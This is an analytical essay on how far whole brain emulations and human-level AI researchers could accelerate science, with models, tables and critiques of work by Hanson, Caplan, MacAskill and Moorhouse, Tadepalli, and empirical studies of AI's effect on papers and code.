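This requires emulating particular people. A generic emulation built from many brains would not have any one person's talent, and might be no better at research than an average adult. The scan also kills the person, at least temporarily, so only people who accept that could be emulated. Many of the best scientists would presumably refuse, or agree only near the end of their lives.

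Small errors could also spoil an emulation. Common drugs and minor genetic differences change how people think while leaving the brain's wiring largely intact. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might resemble someone on long-term medication, and that a worse one might be effectively drunk or insane. Such errors would probably damage research ability before most other abilities.

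In *The Age of Em*, Hanson uses how people behave to predict how a society of emulations, or "ems", would behave, but he also says that owners would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. The economist Bryan Caplan objects in a 2016 review for Econlib that owners would pick docile workaholics with little private life, so ordinary human behaviour would be a poor guide. He is probably right about routine jobs, but in research, an owner who selected for obedience might lose the stubbornness that makes some scientists pursue an idea when everyone tells them to drop it.

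Training is a more reliable gain, because copying a trained emulation would greatly ease the burden of knowledge. But a million copies of an emulation with one doctorate would all know the same subject, so a project that needs a chemist, a statistician and an engineer would need three trained originals.

Sotala suggests that digital minds could exchange skills as separate modules. This may be possible for AI designed for the purpose. In a brain, a skill is spread across many connections that also store other things, and nobody knows how to transfer it alone to another brain. To give an existing copy a new skill, its owner would have to replace it with a trained copy, which would lose whatever the old one had learned in the meantime.

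### Time: faster thought and longer careers

Sotala notes that even a mind running just 10 per cent faster than a human gains more than an extra month every year. But early emulations would probably not run thousands of times as fast as people. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the limit at about five times human speed with present connections between chips.

The limit exists because the computer has to update the neurons in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and thousands of chips must all finish each step before any can begin the next. At five times normal speed, they have 20 microseconds per step. At ten times normal speed, they have only 10 microseconds, but the calculation alone takes about 11. Better chips would raise the limit, but Sotala points out that computers have lately gained more from working in parallel than from running faster.

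Experiments would still take as long as before. If a project's time is split evenly between thinking and experiments, thinking five times as fast would make the whole project only about 1.7 times as fast.

Emulations could also work longer hours and avoid death from old age. Shulman has proposed copying an emulation when it is rested and motivated, deleting it when it tires and starting again from the saved copy. That would suit routine work, but it has a serious flaw in research because the saved copy does not remember what the deleted one found out. It would have to rely on notes, which omit much of what a researcher learns in a day. Shulman's other suggestion, editing out the effects of fatigue, avoids this problem but requires a much better understanding of the brain.

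In the passages that Caplan quotes, Hanson describes ems retiring when they are no longer competitive, rather than working for ever. An em with 200 years of experience might be very wise or hopelessly set in its ways. We can't tell which, because no human career has lasted that long. Its owner could instead keep restarting it from the age at which it did its best work, but it would lose everything it had learned since.

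### Contact: fast exchange and shared aims

Sotala gives two reasons why digital minds might communicate better than people. Copies attach much the same meanings to words, so they should misunderstand each other less, and digital minds could exchange far more information at once. The first reason applies well to recently copied emulations, but the second is doubtful because a faithful emulation of a human brain takes in speech and text as a human does. It can read faster only if it runs faster, and sending thoughts directly from one brain to another would require knowing how each brain stores them.

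Shared aims might matter more. Human researchers compete for jobs, money and credit, and sometimes hide results from one another. Shulman (2010), in *Whole brain emulation and the evolution of superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. A copy might accept deletion if it regarded the surviving copies as itself. Members of such a group would not need to hide results from one another to publish first.

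This willingness is far from certain. After a year apart, two copies of an ambitious scientist may each want the prize for themselves. Sotala admits that emulations might cooperate no better than people do now. Owners could select people who get on well with their own copies, but that would narrow the choice further and might exclude some of the most able scientists.

If cooperation did work, it could raise λ by reducing duplicated effort. It could also make groups settle on a wrong answer too early. Keeping some copies apart would help less than it does with people, because copies tend to make the same mistakes.

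### A worked example

To see how much this could add up to, suppose that:

- the world has 100 million H100-equivalent chips at the end of 2027, and one emulation needs 20,000 of them;
- emulations run at five times human speed and spend 80 hours of each subjective week on research, which makes 400 hours per calendar week, as much as ten people working 40 hours each;
- the people copied are ten times as productive per hour as the average researcher;
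- the world has the equivalent of 10 million full-time human researchers.

The two hardware figures and the speed are rough estimates from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, which gives a range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips per emulation. The other numbers are illustrative, and the tenfold ability is high if the first emulations are generic. With these numbers, each emulation does the work of 100 average researchers.

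The last three columns of the table show the rate of discovery relative to today's, at the present level of technology. The final column assumes that laboratories stay as they are, with σ = 0.75 and equal weights for labour and equipment.

| Chips per emulation | Share of the world's AI chips | Emulations | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.75, fixed equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1% | 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
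| 20,000 | 100% | 5,000 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 20 | 1% | 50,000 | 1.36 | 1.18 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 100% | 5 million | 19 | 4.8 | 2.8 |

If each emulation needed 20,000 chips, running emulations on every AI chip in the world would speed up discovery by about 4 per cent. Doubling the effective research workforce would take 100,000 emulations, which would need 20 times as many AI chips as the world has.

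The lower rows are based on the assumption that engineers can cut the computation an emulation needs by a factor of a thousand. The forum post cites Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that about 10^15 operations per second would be enough for the brain's cognitive work, roughly a thousandth of what a detailed emulation needs. But a program could do this work without being a faithful copy of anyone. The post reaches no conclusion about how far such compression could go, and expresses doubt that it would preserve a person's behaviour over months or years.

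In the last row, the emulations do as much work as 500 million average researchers, 50 times the human total. Discovery would increase 19-fold if equipment grew as well, but less than threefold if equipment stayed fixed. If the 19-fold increase were permanent, technology would eventually reach about 3.4 times the level it would otherwise have had, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4.

Cost leads to much the same conclusion. At $2 per chip per hour, an emulation that needs 20,000 chips costs $40,000 an hour to run. In this example, an hour's worth of average research costs about $1,700, compared with about $200 for a senior human worker. If each emulation needed only 20 chips, that hour of research would cost less than $2. The 20,000 chips could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, so emulations would compete with other AI for hardware and with people for work.

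Emulations may also arrive too late to compete with AI. The post predicts human-level AI within 20 years, and at least about another year before a human emulation, even with that AI's help. Scanning and chemical preparation take time however clever the designers are, and any sensible team would test the method on several mice first.

### How fast would the economy change?

Hanson's undated draft *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy before and after machines can replace human workers. Output grows by 4.3 per cent a year before the change, doubling every 16 years, and by 45 per cent a year afterwards, doubling every 18 months. If some jobs remain exclusively human, perhaps because customers like being served by a person, the later doubling time is 27 months.

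This result does not depend on faster science. Hanson assumes that general technology improves by 1 per cent a year and that computer prices halve every two years, before and after the change. Output grows faster because owners can build more machine workers whenever it is profitable, and those workers keep getting cheaper. If computer prices stopped falling, the same equation would give growth of about 4.3 per cent with machine workers, no faster than in his starting economy.

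In another version, technology improves with experience in production. Reducing human labour's weight in production from 25 to 24.1 per cent shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and reducing it to 24 per cent makes growth accelerate without limit. This sensitivity makes the model hard to trust, and Hanson prefers the simpler version because he wants conservative estimates.

*The Age of Em* makes the much bolder assumption that the economy doubles every month. Hanson argues that a 3D printer able to make half its own parts in three days could reproduce itself in about five weeks, even if the other half took ten times as long to make. He also extrapolates from history, in which farming and then industry each sped up growth by a large factor.

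In his Econlib review, Caplan calls these arguments astoundingly weak. He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, including planning rules, natural resources and any essential task that emulations do badly and people must do slowly. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the growth rate. The objection to the printer is sound, because an em economy would need advanced chips and the factories that make them, which no 3D printer can produce. Two past transitions are also weak evidence for predicting a third. But Caplan has no model to support his own estimate, and a cheap labour force that owners can copy would surely be one of the largest economic changes in history.

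In his draft, Hanson treats machine workers as competitors in a labour market. Shulman is more concerned with how related copies might act together. If they formed a superorganism and pooled their earnings, they could gain economic power much faster than the average worker in Hanson's model. Shulman thinks such groups could increase the risk that human values are overridden, but could also help solve problems that require worldwide coordination.

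### Copying and deleting minds

If emulations have experiences as people do, deleting a tired copy and restarting a rested one may amount to killing someone every day. A copy might accept this because other copies survive, but its owner could also have selected it for that attitude. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* describes a similar problem with making emulations cheaper, because engineers might have to put an emulated person through years of experience to generate training data.

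Caplan asks why owners would not use hunger, pain or the threat of death to make emulations work harder. Hanson replies in the book that employers in advanced industries rarely use pain, which suggests that it does not motivate workers well. Caplan answers that today's workers would quit, and points out that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit, worked very hard out of fear.

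## How much research could AI add without exceeding the best humans?

AI that is no better than the best human researchers could do an enormous amount of research, because the number of copies could grow several-fold every year. The effect on technological progress is far less certain. With the same growth in AI research, different equations give from about 35 to 280 years' worth of progress in a decade. Fields that depend on slow experiments would probably be near the lower end.

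### Counting AI researchers

The size of an AI research workforce is the computing power available to run models divided by the computing power needed to do one researcher's work. A faithful brain emulation might need 20,000 AI chips. Other AI needs far fewer, because a model running on a dozen chips can handle many requests at once and writes faster than a person.

In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed estimates that a model running on one Nvidia H100 chip does an hour of expert work in half an hour, on tasks that current models can already do. The world had about 4 million H100-equivalent chips at the end of 2024. Models running on all of them could have done 8 million hours of expert work every hour. Since chips can work 168 hours a week and people work about 40, that equals about 34 million full-time workers, compared with roughly a billion human knowledge workers.

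In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published by the research institute Epoch AI, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) divide the number of tokens (fragments of words) that OpenAI's models process in a day by the number that a person gets through in a day of reading, thinking and writing. The result is 7 million digital workers, although the article's summary gives tens of millions. Human thought doesn't come in tokens, so the divisor is partly a guess, and a tenfold error in it changes the estimate tenfold.

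Both estimates cover only tasks that AI can already do. A model that can write the code for an experiment can replace a programmer, but it can't replace a scientist unless it can also judge whether the experiment is worth running.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives speed separately from the number of copies. It predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading AI company could run about a million copies at 50 times human speed, using 6 per cent of its computing power. Together they would have as much thinking time as 50 million people working around the clock. But the forecast is about superintelligent AI, so it is weak evidence of what systems of human ability could add.

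Suppose the world has 100 million H100-equivalent chips at the end of 2027, as in the emulation example, and uses 5 per cent of them for research. If each of these chips does two hours of expert work per hour, together they would do as much work as 42 million full-time researchers. That is about four times the number of human researchers today, but again only on tasks that AI can do.

### How fast the number could grow

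Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of AI researchers of a given ability could grow 25-fold a year, because the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold and the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold. As evidence for the tenfold fall, they note that GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022 and a better model cost about $0.04 by early 2025.

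The tenfold figure is probably too high. Prices fall partly because chips get cheaper, which also helps companies get more computing power, so multiplying the two figures counts part of the gain twice. One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's footnotes implies that when training becomes ten times as efficient, models become only about 3.2 times cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate by Gundlach and others that is also about 3.2-fold a year. That estimate excludes gains from better hardware and is based on the prices of a small set of open models. With 2.5 times as many chips each year, the AI workforce would grow about eightfold a year.

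MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario is lower still. It begins when AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers together, which they think likely within two decades. Training runs then stop growing. Each year, algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient and computing power for running models doubles, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or almost ten million-fold over a decade. (At one point they describe this scenario as ten billion-fold, which doesn't match their table.) Their aggressive scenario keeps the 25-fold annual growth, which multiplies research effort by about 10^14 over the decade.

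MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a significant fraction of AI would work on research, but not necessarily most of it. If that fraction stays constant, its size affects when AI catches up with human researchers but not how fast research by AI grows afterwards. Even the conservative scenario needs algorithms 10,000 times as efficient and a thousand times as much computing power for running models, and nobody knows whether such large gains are still available.

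### From research effort to technology

With λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and technology growing at 1.25 per cent a year at the start, the idea production function can be rearranged to give the level of technology after ten years:

A^2.4 = 1 + 2.4 × 0.0125 × (the total of S^0.75 over the ten years)

S is research effort as a multiple of its starting level. If S grows fivefold a year, the total is about 145,000, which makes A^2.4 about 4,340 and A about 33. That is about 280 years of progress at the old pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse report about 50, which they describe as more than 300 years, so the difference hardly affects their argument. A century's worth of progress would take five and a half years.

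By the same equation, making a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 2.2-fold a year, or 2,700-fold in total. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that it requires 600-fold growth or more. Both figures are far below ten million, so MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusion looks safe, provided the equation still holds when research effort is millions of times what it is today.

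MacAskill and Moorhouse give an alternative in a footnote, and credit the economist Phil Trammell with the point behind it. Some research tasks are easy to divide among many workers and others are not. A growing AI workforce would do the divisible ones first, until extra researchers had almost nothing useful to do but wait for experiments that must follow one another. They represent this with a logarithm:

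growth rate of A = θ × ln(S)

They choose the units of S so that the elasticity is 0.75 today, as before, and drop the assumption that ideas get harder to find. If technology initially grows at 1.5 per cent a year, ten million times the effort raises growth to 19.6 per cent, 13 times the old rate, but only by the end of the decade. Over the ten years, technology improves 2.9-fold, which is 70 years of progress at the old pace rather than a century.

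The table compares these results with some other assumptions. AI research effort grows fivefold a year throughout, except in the third row.

| Assumption | Technology after ten years | Years of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 | 33 times | 279 |
| λ = 0.4, β = 1.28 | 9 times | 175 |
| First row, but effort stops growing after five years | 6 times | 143 |
| First row, with fixed laboratories (30% share, σ = 1) | 8 times | 171 |
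| First row, with fixed laboratories (30% weight, σ = 0.75) | at most 2.0 times | at most 57 |
| Logarithm, ideas no harder to find | 2.9 times | 70 |
| Logarithm, β = 2.4 | 1.7 times | 35 |

The form of the equation affects the result more than how long AI research keeps growing. Stopping the growth after five years only halves the years of progress, even though AI effort reaches about 3,000 times its starting level instead of ten million times. Replacing the power of S with a logarithm cuts the years of progress by three quarters, even though ideas no longer get harder to find in that version.

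Nobody knows which form is right for increases this large. The power and the logarithm give the same result for a small increase in research effort from today's level, because MacAskill and Moorhouse chose the units so that they would. After a twentyfold increase, progress is 9.5 times as fast under the power but only 3.2 times as fast under the logarithm. The logarithm can't describe the roughly twentyfold growth in research effort since the 1930s, because it implies no progress at all when effort was below about a quarter of today's level. It could still be the better guide to the future if the tasks that are easy to divide run out. In the logarithmic version, the elasticity falls from 0.75 to 0.06 by the end of the decade, so doubling the AI workforce again would speed up progress by only 4 per cent.

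The fourth row uses MacAskill and Moorhouse's own allowance for physical inputs, based on American data in which labour makes up about 70 per cent of research spending. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is still more likely than not. But their allowance sets σ at 1, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. If σ is instead 0.75, about what Growiec and colleagues estimated, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could not produce a century of progress in ten years unless the laboratories grew too.

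### Tasks that no copy can do

All these equations add up AI labour as if enough copies of any program could do any research. Tadepalli uses Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, to illustrate the problem. If researchers differed only in how much they produce, enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Radford, which is implausible.

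Running many copies of an AI helps when answers are easy to check. If a program solves a problem once in a thousand independent attempts on average, a thousand attempts have a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once. But if the program has no chance of finding the answer, or nobody can tell the right answer from the wrong ones, a million copies are no better than one. Extra copies can therefore help find proofs that a computer can verify, but they mostly don't help decide which research programme to pursue for the next five years.

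Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into tasks that are all necessary, and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. People do whatever AI can't, and the company assigns people and computing power so as to get as much research as possible. However cheap AI becomes, research effort can't exceed

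L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers, α is here the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's main value, the model gives these multiples of what the human researchers would achieve alone:

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
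| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 207 | 367 |
| 99% | 11 | 959 | 134,000 |

Research effort is high only when AI labour is plentiful and AI can do most tasks. If AI can do 50 per cent of tasks, a hundred times as much AI labour adds only about a third to research effort. With ten times as much AI labour as human labour, raising that share from 90 to 99 per cent adds nothing, because the same computing power has to cover more tasks. The limits are higher than in Jones and Tonetti's model of weak links because people whose tasks AI takes over can move to the remaining ones. That is realistic for programmers in an AI company, but a statistician whose work AI has taken over can't do surgery on mice without training.

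Nobody has a complete list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from time horizons. A program's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the program completes successfully half the time. The evaluation group METR measures horizons on mostly software tasks. From the lengths of 96 of these tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining work, with a plausible range of 30 to 73 per cent. If AI could do half the work now, it could do 80 per cent after one doubling and 92 per cent after two, using the 60 per cent estimate.

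This is a clever use of the available data, but it assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. AI may be unable to do some short tasks for years, such as noticing that a result looks wrong. METR's tasks also have clear goals, whereas much of a researcher's job is choosing the goal. Tadepalli treats better work and cheaper work as interchangeable within each task, so the difficulty about Radford recurs on a smaller scale. The model covers only AI research and leaves out the computing power that experiments use. In a laboratory science, AI would also be unable to do most of the physical work.

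### Where AI researchers would be most useful

If AI could do some research much more cheaply than people, human researchers would move to other questions. In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) model two kinds of knowledge worker. Routine workers apply existing knowledge, with some uncertainty. Geniuses create new knowledge, which costs more the further it is from what is already known.

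Suppose metallurgists know the melting points of alloys with 10 and 20 per cent tin. A routine worker can guess the melting point at 15 per cent fairly well, because known answers lie on both sides. A guess for 40 per cent would be poor, so a measurement there adds most. In the model, scarce geniuses should likewise work mainly at the boundaries of a field instead of filling gaps between known answers. When AI geniuses arrive, human geniuses at first specialise in the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where they have the greatest advantage over AI. In the long run, AI may displace routine workers entirely if its efficiency approaches that of human geniuses.

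The model suggests that AI of human ability would quickly fill gaps in a field's knowledge, while people continued to extend its edges. But the model is deliberately simple, and real questions don't lie along a line. It also assumes that there will still be human geniuses. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that AI which displaces early-career workers also threatens the way people acquire expertise. A field that stopped training junior researchers would eventually run out of people able to answer the distant questions.

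Competition between companies could also change what they work on. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models companies that invent by combining existing ideas. Combining distant ideas succeeds less often than combining similar ones, but adds more knowledge when it works. AI makes every combination easier, especially distant ones, which by itself would encourage ambitious research. But AI also helps competitors, and a successful company earns monopoly profits only until the next invention replaces its own. A radical invention also gives competitors more to build on.

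In their main simulation, companies attempt more distant combinations as AI does more of the research tasks, until its share reaches about 80 per cent. They then shift back towards safer combinations, but further automation still speeds up the growth of knowledge because inventions become more frequent. In a second simulation, distant combinations bring larger gains and open up more opportunities for competitors, and research is less crowded. Companies then begin to shift back when AI does about 25 per cent of the tasks, and beyond about 70 per cent, further automation slows the growth of knowledge.

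That slowdown is a possibility rather than a forecast, because the parameters are illustrative. If radical inventions helped competitors no more than modest ones do, automation would always push companies towards more distant combinations. The mechanism depends on monopoly profits, so it applies much better to drug companies than to mathematicians. Bazzichi and colleagues suggest that longer protection for inventors could encourage more radical research.

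### Experiments, trials and approval

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology the most, because researchers can make progress there by reasoning or simulation. They expect smaller gains in high-energy physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

Drug development shows how strict the limits could be. Suppose a new drug takes ten years: three to find and design it, six to test it in patients and one to get official approval. If AI did the first part instantly, the drug would still take seven years. Rules can also delay approval. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a key American meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly in part because the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Governments can change such rules, but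 they can't make a five-year trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks finish sooner. AI might find early signs that predict the result, but someone would still have to wait and check that those signs were reliable.

Choosing better experiments could help more than thinking faster. If one in ten drugs that enter trials works, and better design raises this to one in three, the same hospitals and patients would yield more than three times as many new drugs, even though each drug would take nearly as long as before. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that when experiments are scarce, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of research labour on designing them and analysing the results. Much better experiments are surely possible, but each improvement leaves less room for the next, since the success rate cannot exceed 100%.

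Simulation can replace some experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse's best example is AlphaFold, which researchers have used to predict more than 200 million protein structures. They estimate that matching one year of AlphaFold's output by experiment would have taken 80 years and 300 billion hours of research. The comparison exaggerates AlphaFold's value, because nobody would have paid to determine most of those structures in a laboratory. AlphaFold also learned from structures that laboratories had worked out, and where such data don't exist, someone has to collect them first. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that experiments still show more about how a protein folds and binds to other molecules.

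They also argue that progress depends on the average across fields, so a century's worth could arrive in a decade even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. In a footnote they concede that the economy is not a simple average of its sectors. Farming employed a large part of the American workforce in 1900 and now accounts for less than 1 per cent of the economy, partly because people did not want much more food when it became cheap. If software and mathematics became almost free, they too might shrink as a share of the economy, and the slow fields would count for more. Someone with cancer would also gain little from rapid progress in other fields if medicine did not advance.

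Over a longer period, robots could run more experiments and build more laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of general-purpose robots in early 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person, but they expect rapid improvement. In one of their examples, automated factories build more of themselves, doubling in number about every two and a half years. If research equipment grew that fast, the limit in the fifth row of the first table would rise from 57 to about 93 years of progress in a decade. Robots would help much less with experiments that have to wait for patients or for earlier experiments.

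## What has AI done to scientific output so far?

AI has led scientists to write more papers and programmers to write more code, but there is little evidence yet of a similar increase in discoveries. Of the four inputs, AI has mostly affected time, because scientists use it mainly for reading, writing and coding. Mathematics may be an exception. AI now seems to produce its own research results there, although many of them have not been checked by anyone outside the company responsible.

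### Do AI users publish more because of AI?

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in January 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to identify from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and its choices mostly matched experts' on a sample. It identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75 per cent. Most of the period predates chatbots, so the results mainly concern older methods, such as neural networks that classify images.

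On average, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. This does not show that using AI triples a scientist's output, because a scientist counts as an AI user if she has published an AI paper, and people who publish more have more chances to do so. Suppose that AI has no effect on output, that nine in ten scientists publish one paper a year while the tenth publishes ten, and that every paper has the same 0.75 per cent chance of using AI. Scientists with an AI paper that year would still publish about three times as many papers as the others.

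Hao and colleagues also compared scientists with similar early careers, and AI users still published more. This comparison removes only some of the bias, because careers that start alike can diverge. A scientist who later gets a large laboratory will publish more, and will probably have someone in it who uses AI. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI itself contributes to the advantage, but acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause.

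Team size may be a better measure of the gain. AI papers had 5.6 authors on average and other papers 6.9, and junior scientists accounted for about two thirds of the difference. If AI did the work of the missing authors, it raised papers per author by about 24 per cent, which has the same effect as a moderate increase in the number of researchers. But AI projects may need fewer people because they analyse existing data instead of running experiments.

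Junior scientists who used AI led their first project after 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 years for those who didn't. Hao and colleagues counted a paper's last author as its leader, and each author is more likely to be last in a smaller team. Some of the gap may therefore come from how they defined a leader.

### Narrower topics and fewer links

Hao and colleagues also found that AI papers cover a narrower range of subjects. They used a language model to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured the diameter of random batches of papers. Batches of AI papers had a median diameter 4.63 per cent smaller than batches of other papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 smaller fields.

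The 4.63 per cent figure compares AI papers with other papers. It does not show a change over time, although Hao and colleagues describe it as a contraction of science's focus. AI papers were less than 1 per cent of the total, so they cannot have narrowed science as a whole by nearly that much. Papers that share a method also tend to use the same words, so a thousand abstracts that all mention neural networks would lie closer together than a thousand ordinary abstracts even if they covered just as many subjects.

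Their explanation for the narrowing is more convincing than the figure. AI papers cluster in areas with plentiful data, while a topic's popularity and funding priority make almost no difference. Machine learning needs data, so scientists who want to use it have a reason to choose questions that already have data. If many more do so, they will crowd into the same areas, and questions with little data will get less attention.

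The study's evidence on connectedness is harder to interpret. Papers that cite the same AI paper cite one another 22 per cent less often than papers that cite the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call these papers "lonely crowds" and think the researchers behind them overlook and duplicate each other's work. Such duplication would lower λ. But papers citing an AI paper also cover a 3.46 per cent wider range of topics than papers citing non-AI work. A geologist and a cancer researcher who use the same image-recognition method have no reason to cite each other, so some of the missing citations may be harmless.

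### More manuscripts, less informative prose

Chatbots, which run on large language models (LLMs), affect writing more directly. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, noted which words became more common, and looked for the same pattern in later abstracts. They counted an author as an LLM user from the first manuscript that showed this pattern, and compared users with similar authors who showed no sign of LLM use.

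The table's last column shows how much less time each manuscript must have taken if the authors worked the same hours as before and LLMs caused the whole increase.

| Repository | Main subjects | Increase in manuscripts | Implied fall in time per manuscript |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 36% | 27% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 53% | 35% |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 60% | 37% |

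It is hard to believe that LLMs alone produced the figure for biology. Biologists spend much of their time on experiments, and a chatbot from 2023 could hardly have saved a third of the work behind a paper. Some authors may have had finished results that they had not yet written up, which would allow a temporary burst of manuscripts. The method also dates an author's adoption of LLMs from a manuscript, so the adoption date tends to fall in a busy period. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and do not claim to have shown causation.

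Differences between groups of authors suggest that part of the effect is real. The increase was 43 to 89 per cent for scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions, and 24 to 46 per cent for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. LLMs should save the most time for people who find it hard to write in English, and there is no obvious reason why busy periods would produce the same pattern. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that vocabulary in 21.36 million abstracts became sharply more complex in 2024 while sentence structure became simpler. The shift was larger among authors from non-English-speaking countries, which matches the difference in output.

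These gains let more people take part in international science, which is a little like adding researchers. But they are limited, because once an author can write English as fast as a native speaker, better English can't save much more time.

Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether complex writing still indicates good research. They measured complexity by the length of sentences and words, and quality by whether a preprint had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Among preprints without signs of LLM use, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published, but among LLM-assisted preprints they were less likely to be. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference.

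This result concerns how well prose predicts quality, and does not show that LLM-assisted papers are worse on average. It matters for scientific output because editors and readers use good writing to decide which papers deserve their time. If weak papers read as well as strong ones, somebody has to examine every paper's methods to tell them apart. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely on authors' reputations instead, which would cancel some of the benefit to newcomers.

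LLMs may also lead scientists to a wider range of work. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Kusumegi and colleagues compared which arXiv papers people reached through Bing and through Google before and after that date. Bing users opened books 26 per cent more often than the comparison with Google would predict, and also opened newer and less-cited papers. This is better evidence of causation than the manuscript counts, because Microsoft chose the date for reasons unrelated to any scientist's work, though AI enthusiasts may have switched to Bing.

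Authors who adopted LLMs also began to cite slightly less famous and slightly newer work, though the works cited were only 0.38 years newer. This is consistent with the findings of Hao and colleagues, who mostly studied AI as a tool for analysing data. A biologist can use a chatbot to find an obscure book and still choose a research question because there is plenty of data on it.

### Half the time, by scientists' own estimate

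OpenAI released a larger study of its own users in November 2026. According to UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas*, the company analysed over 580,000 messages that 1,819 researchers had sent to ChatGPT, and surveyed 251 scientists. Respondents said they completed research tasks nearly twice as fast with ChatGPT. They estimated that, without AI, programming would take almost three times as long and coming up with ideas twice as long. But about 45 per cent said they had to spend time checking or correcting the answers.

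Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026), a newspaper account in Arabic, also reports that 98 per cent of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery. About half thought it could bring some discoveries forward by three to six years.

The estimates come from a favourable sample. The researchers had applied for a programme that offers free access to 100,000 people at selected institutions, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, and people who expect little from AI are less likely to apply. OpenAI also sells the product, and no independent experts had reviewed the report. To protect privacy, the company used software to sort the messages without anyone reading them, so nobody could check the categories. Respondents also had to guess how long a task would have taken without AI, which is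 hard if they had done it only once.

Even if the estimates are right, they apply to tasks, not whole projects. Suppose AI doubles the speed of half of a professor's research and leaves the rest unchanged. Each project then takes three quarters of the time, which is like having a third more research hours. By Bertolotti and colleagues' estimates, that would raise her output by about 12 to 26 per cent with the same funding. Funding is held fixed here because ChatGPT does not give her laboratory more technicians, more patients for trials or a larger grant.

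*LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) breaks down what scientists asked ChatGPT to do in June and July 2026. Reading and learning made up more than 35 per cent of requests, writing more than 30 per cent, and ideas and hypotheses 7 per cent. The 7 per cent share is compatible with OpenAI's finding that over two thirds of its researchers used ChatGPT for ideas, because many researchers could each do so only occasionally. In a sample of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, data analysis and modelling made up the largest share, at 42 per cent.

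Less than 2 per cent of the ChatGPT requests concerned research administration, although it takes up much of scientists' research time. Either scientists have not yet tried to save time on administration with ChatGPT, or most of the work consists of approvals and meetings that a chatbot can't handle.

### More code, fewer extra releases

A gain in one task shrinks on its way to a finished product, and this is easiest to see in software, because programmers leave a record of every stage. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They studied three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests the next lines of code; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that complete a task on their own.

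The table shows the estimated output of a developer who has adopted all three, compared with output without them. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes and add them to the project.

| Stage | Output relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
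| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

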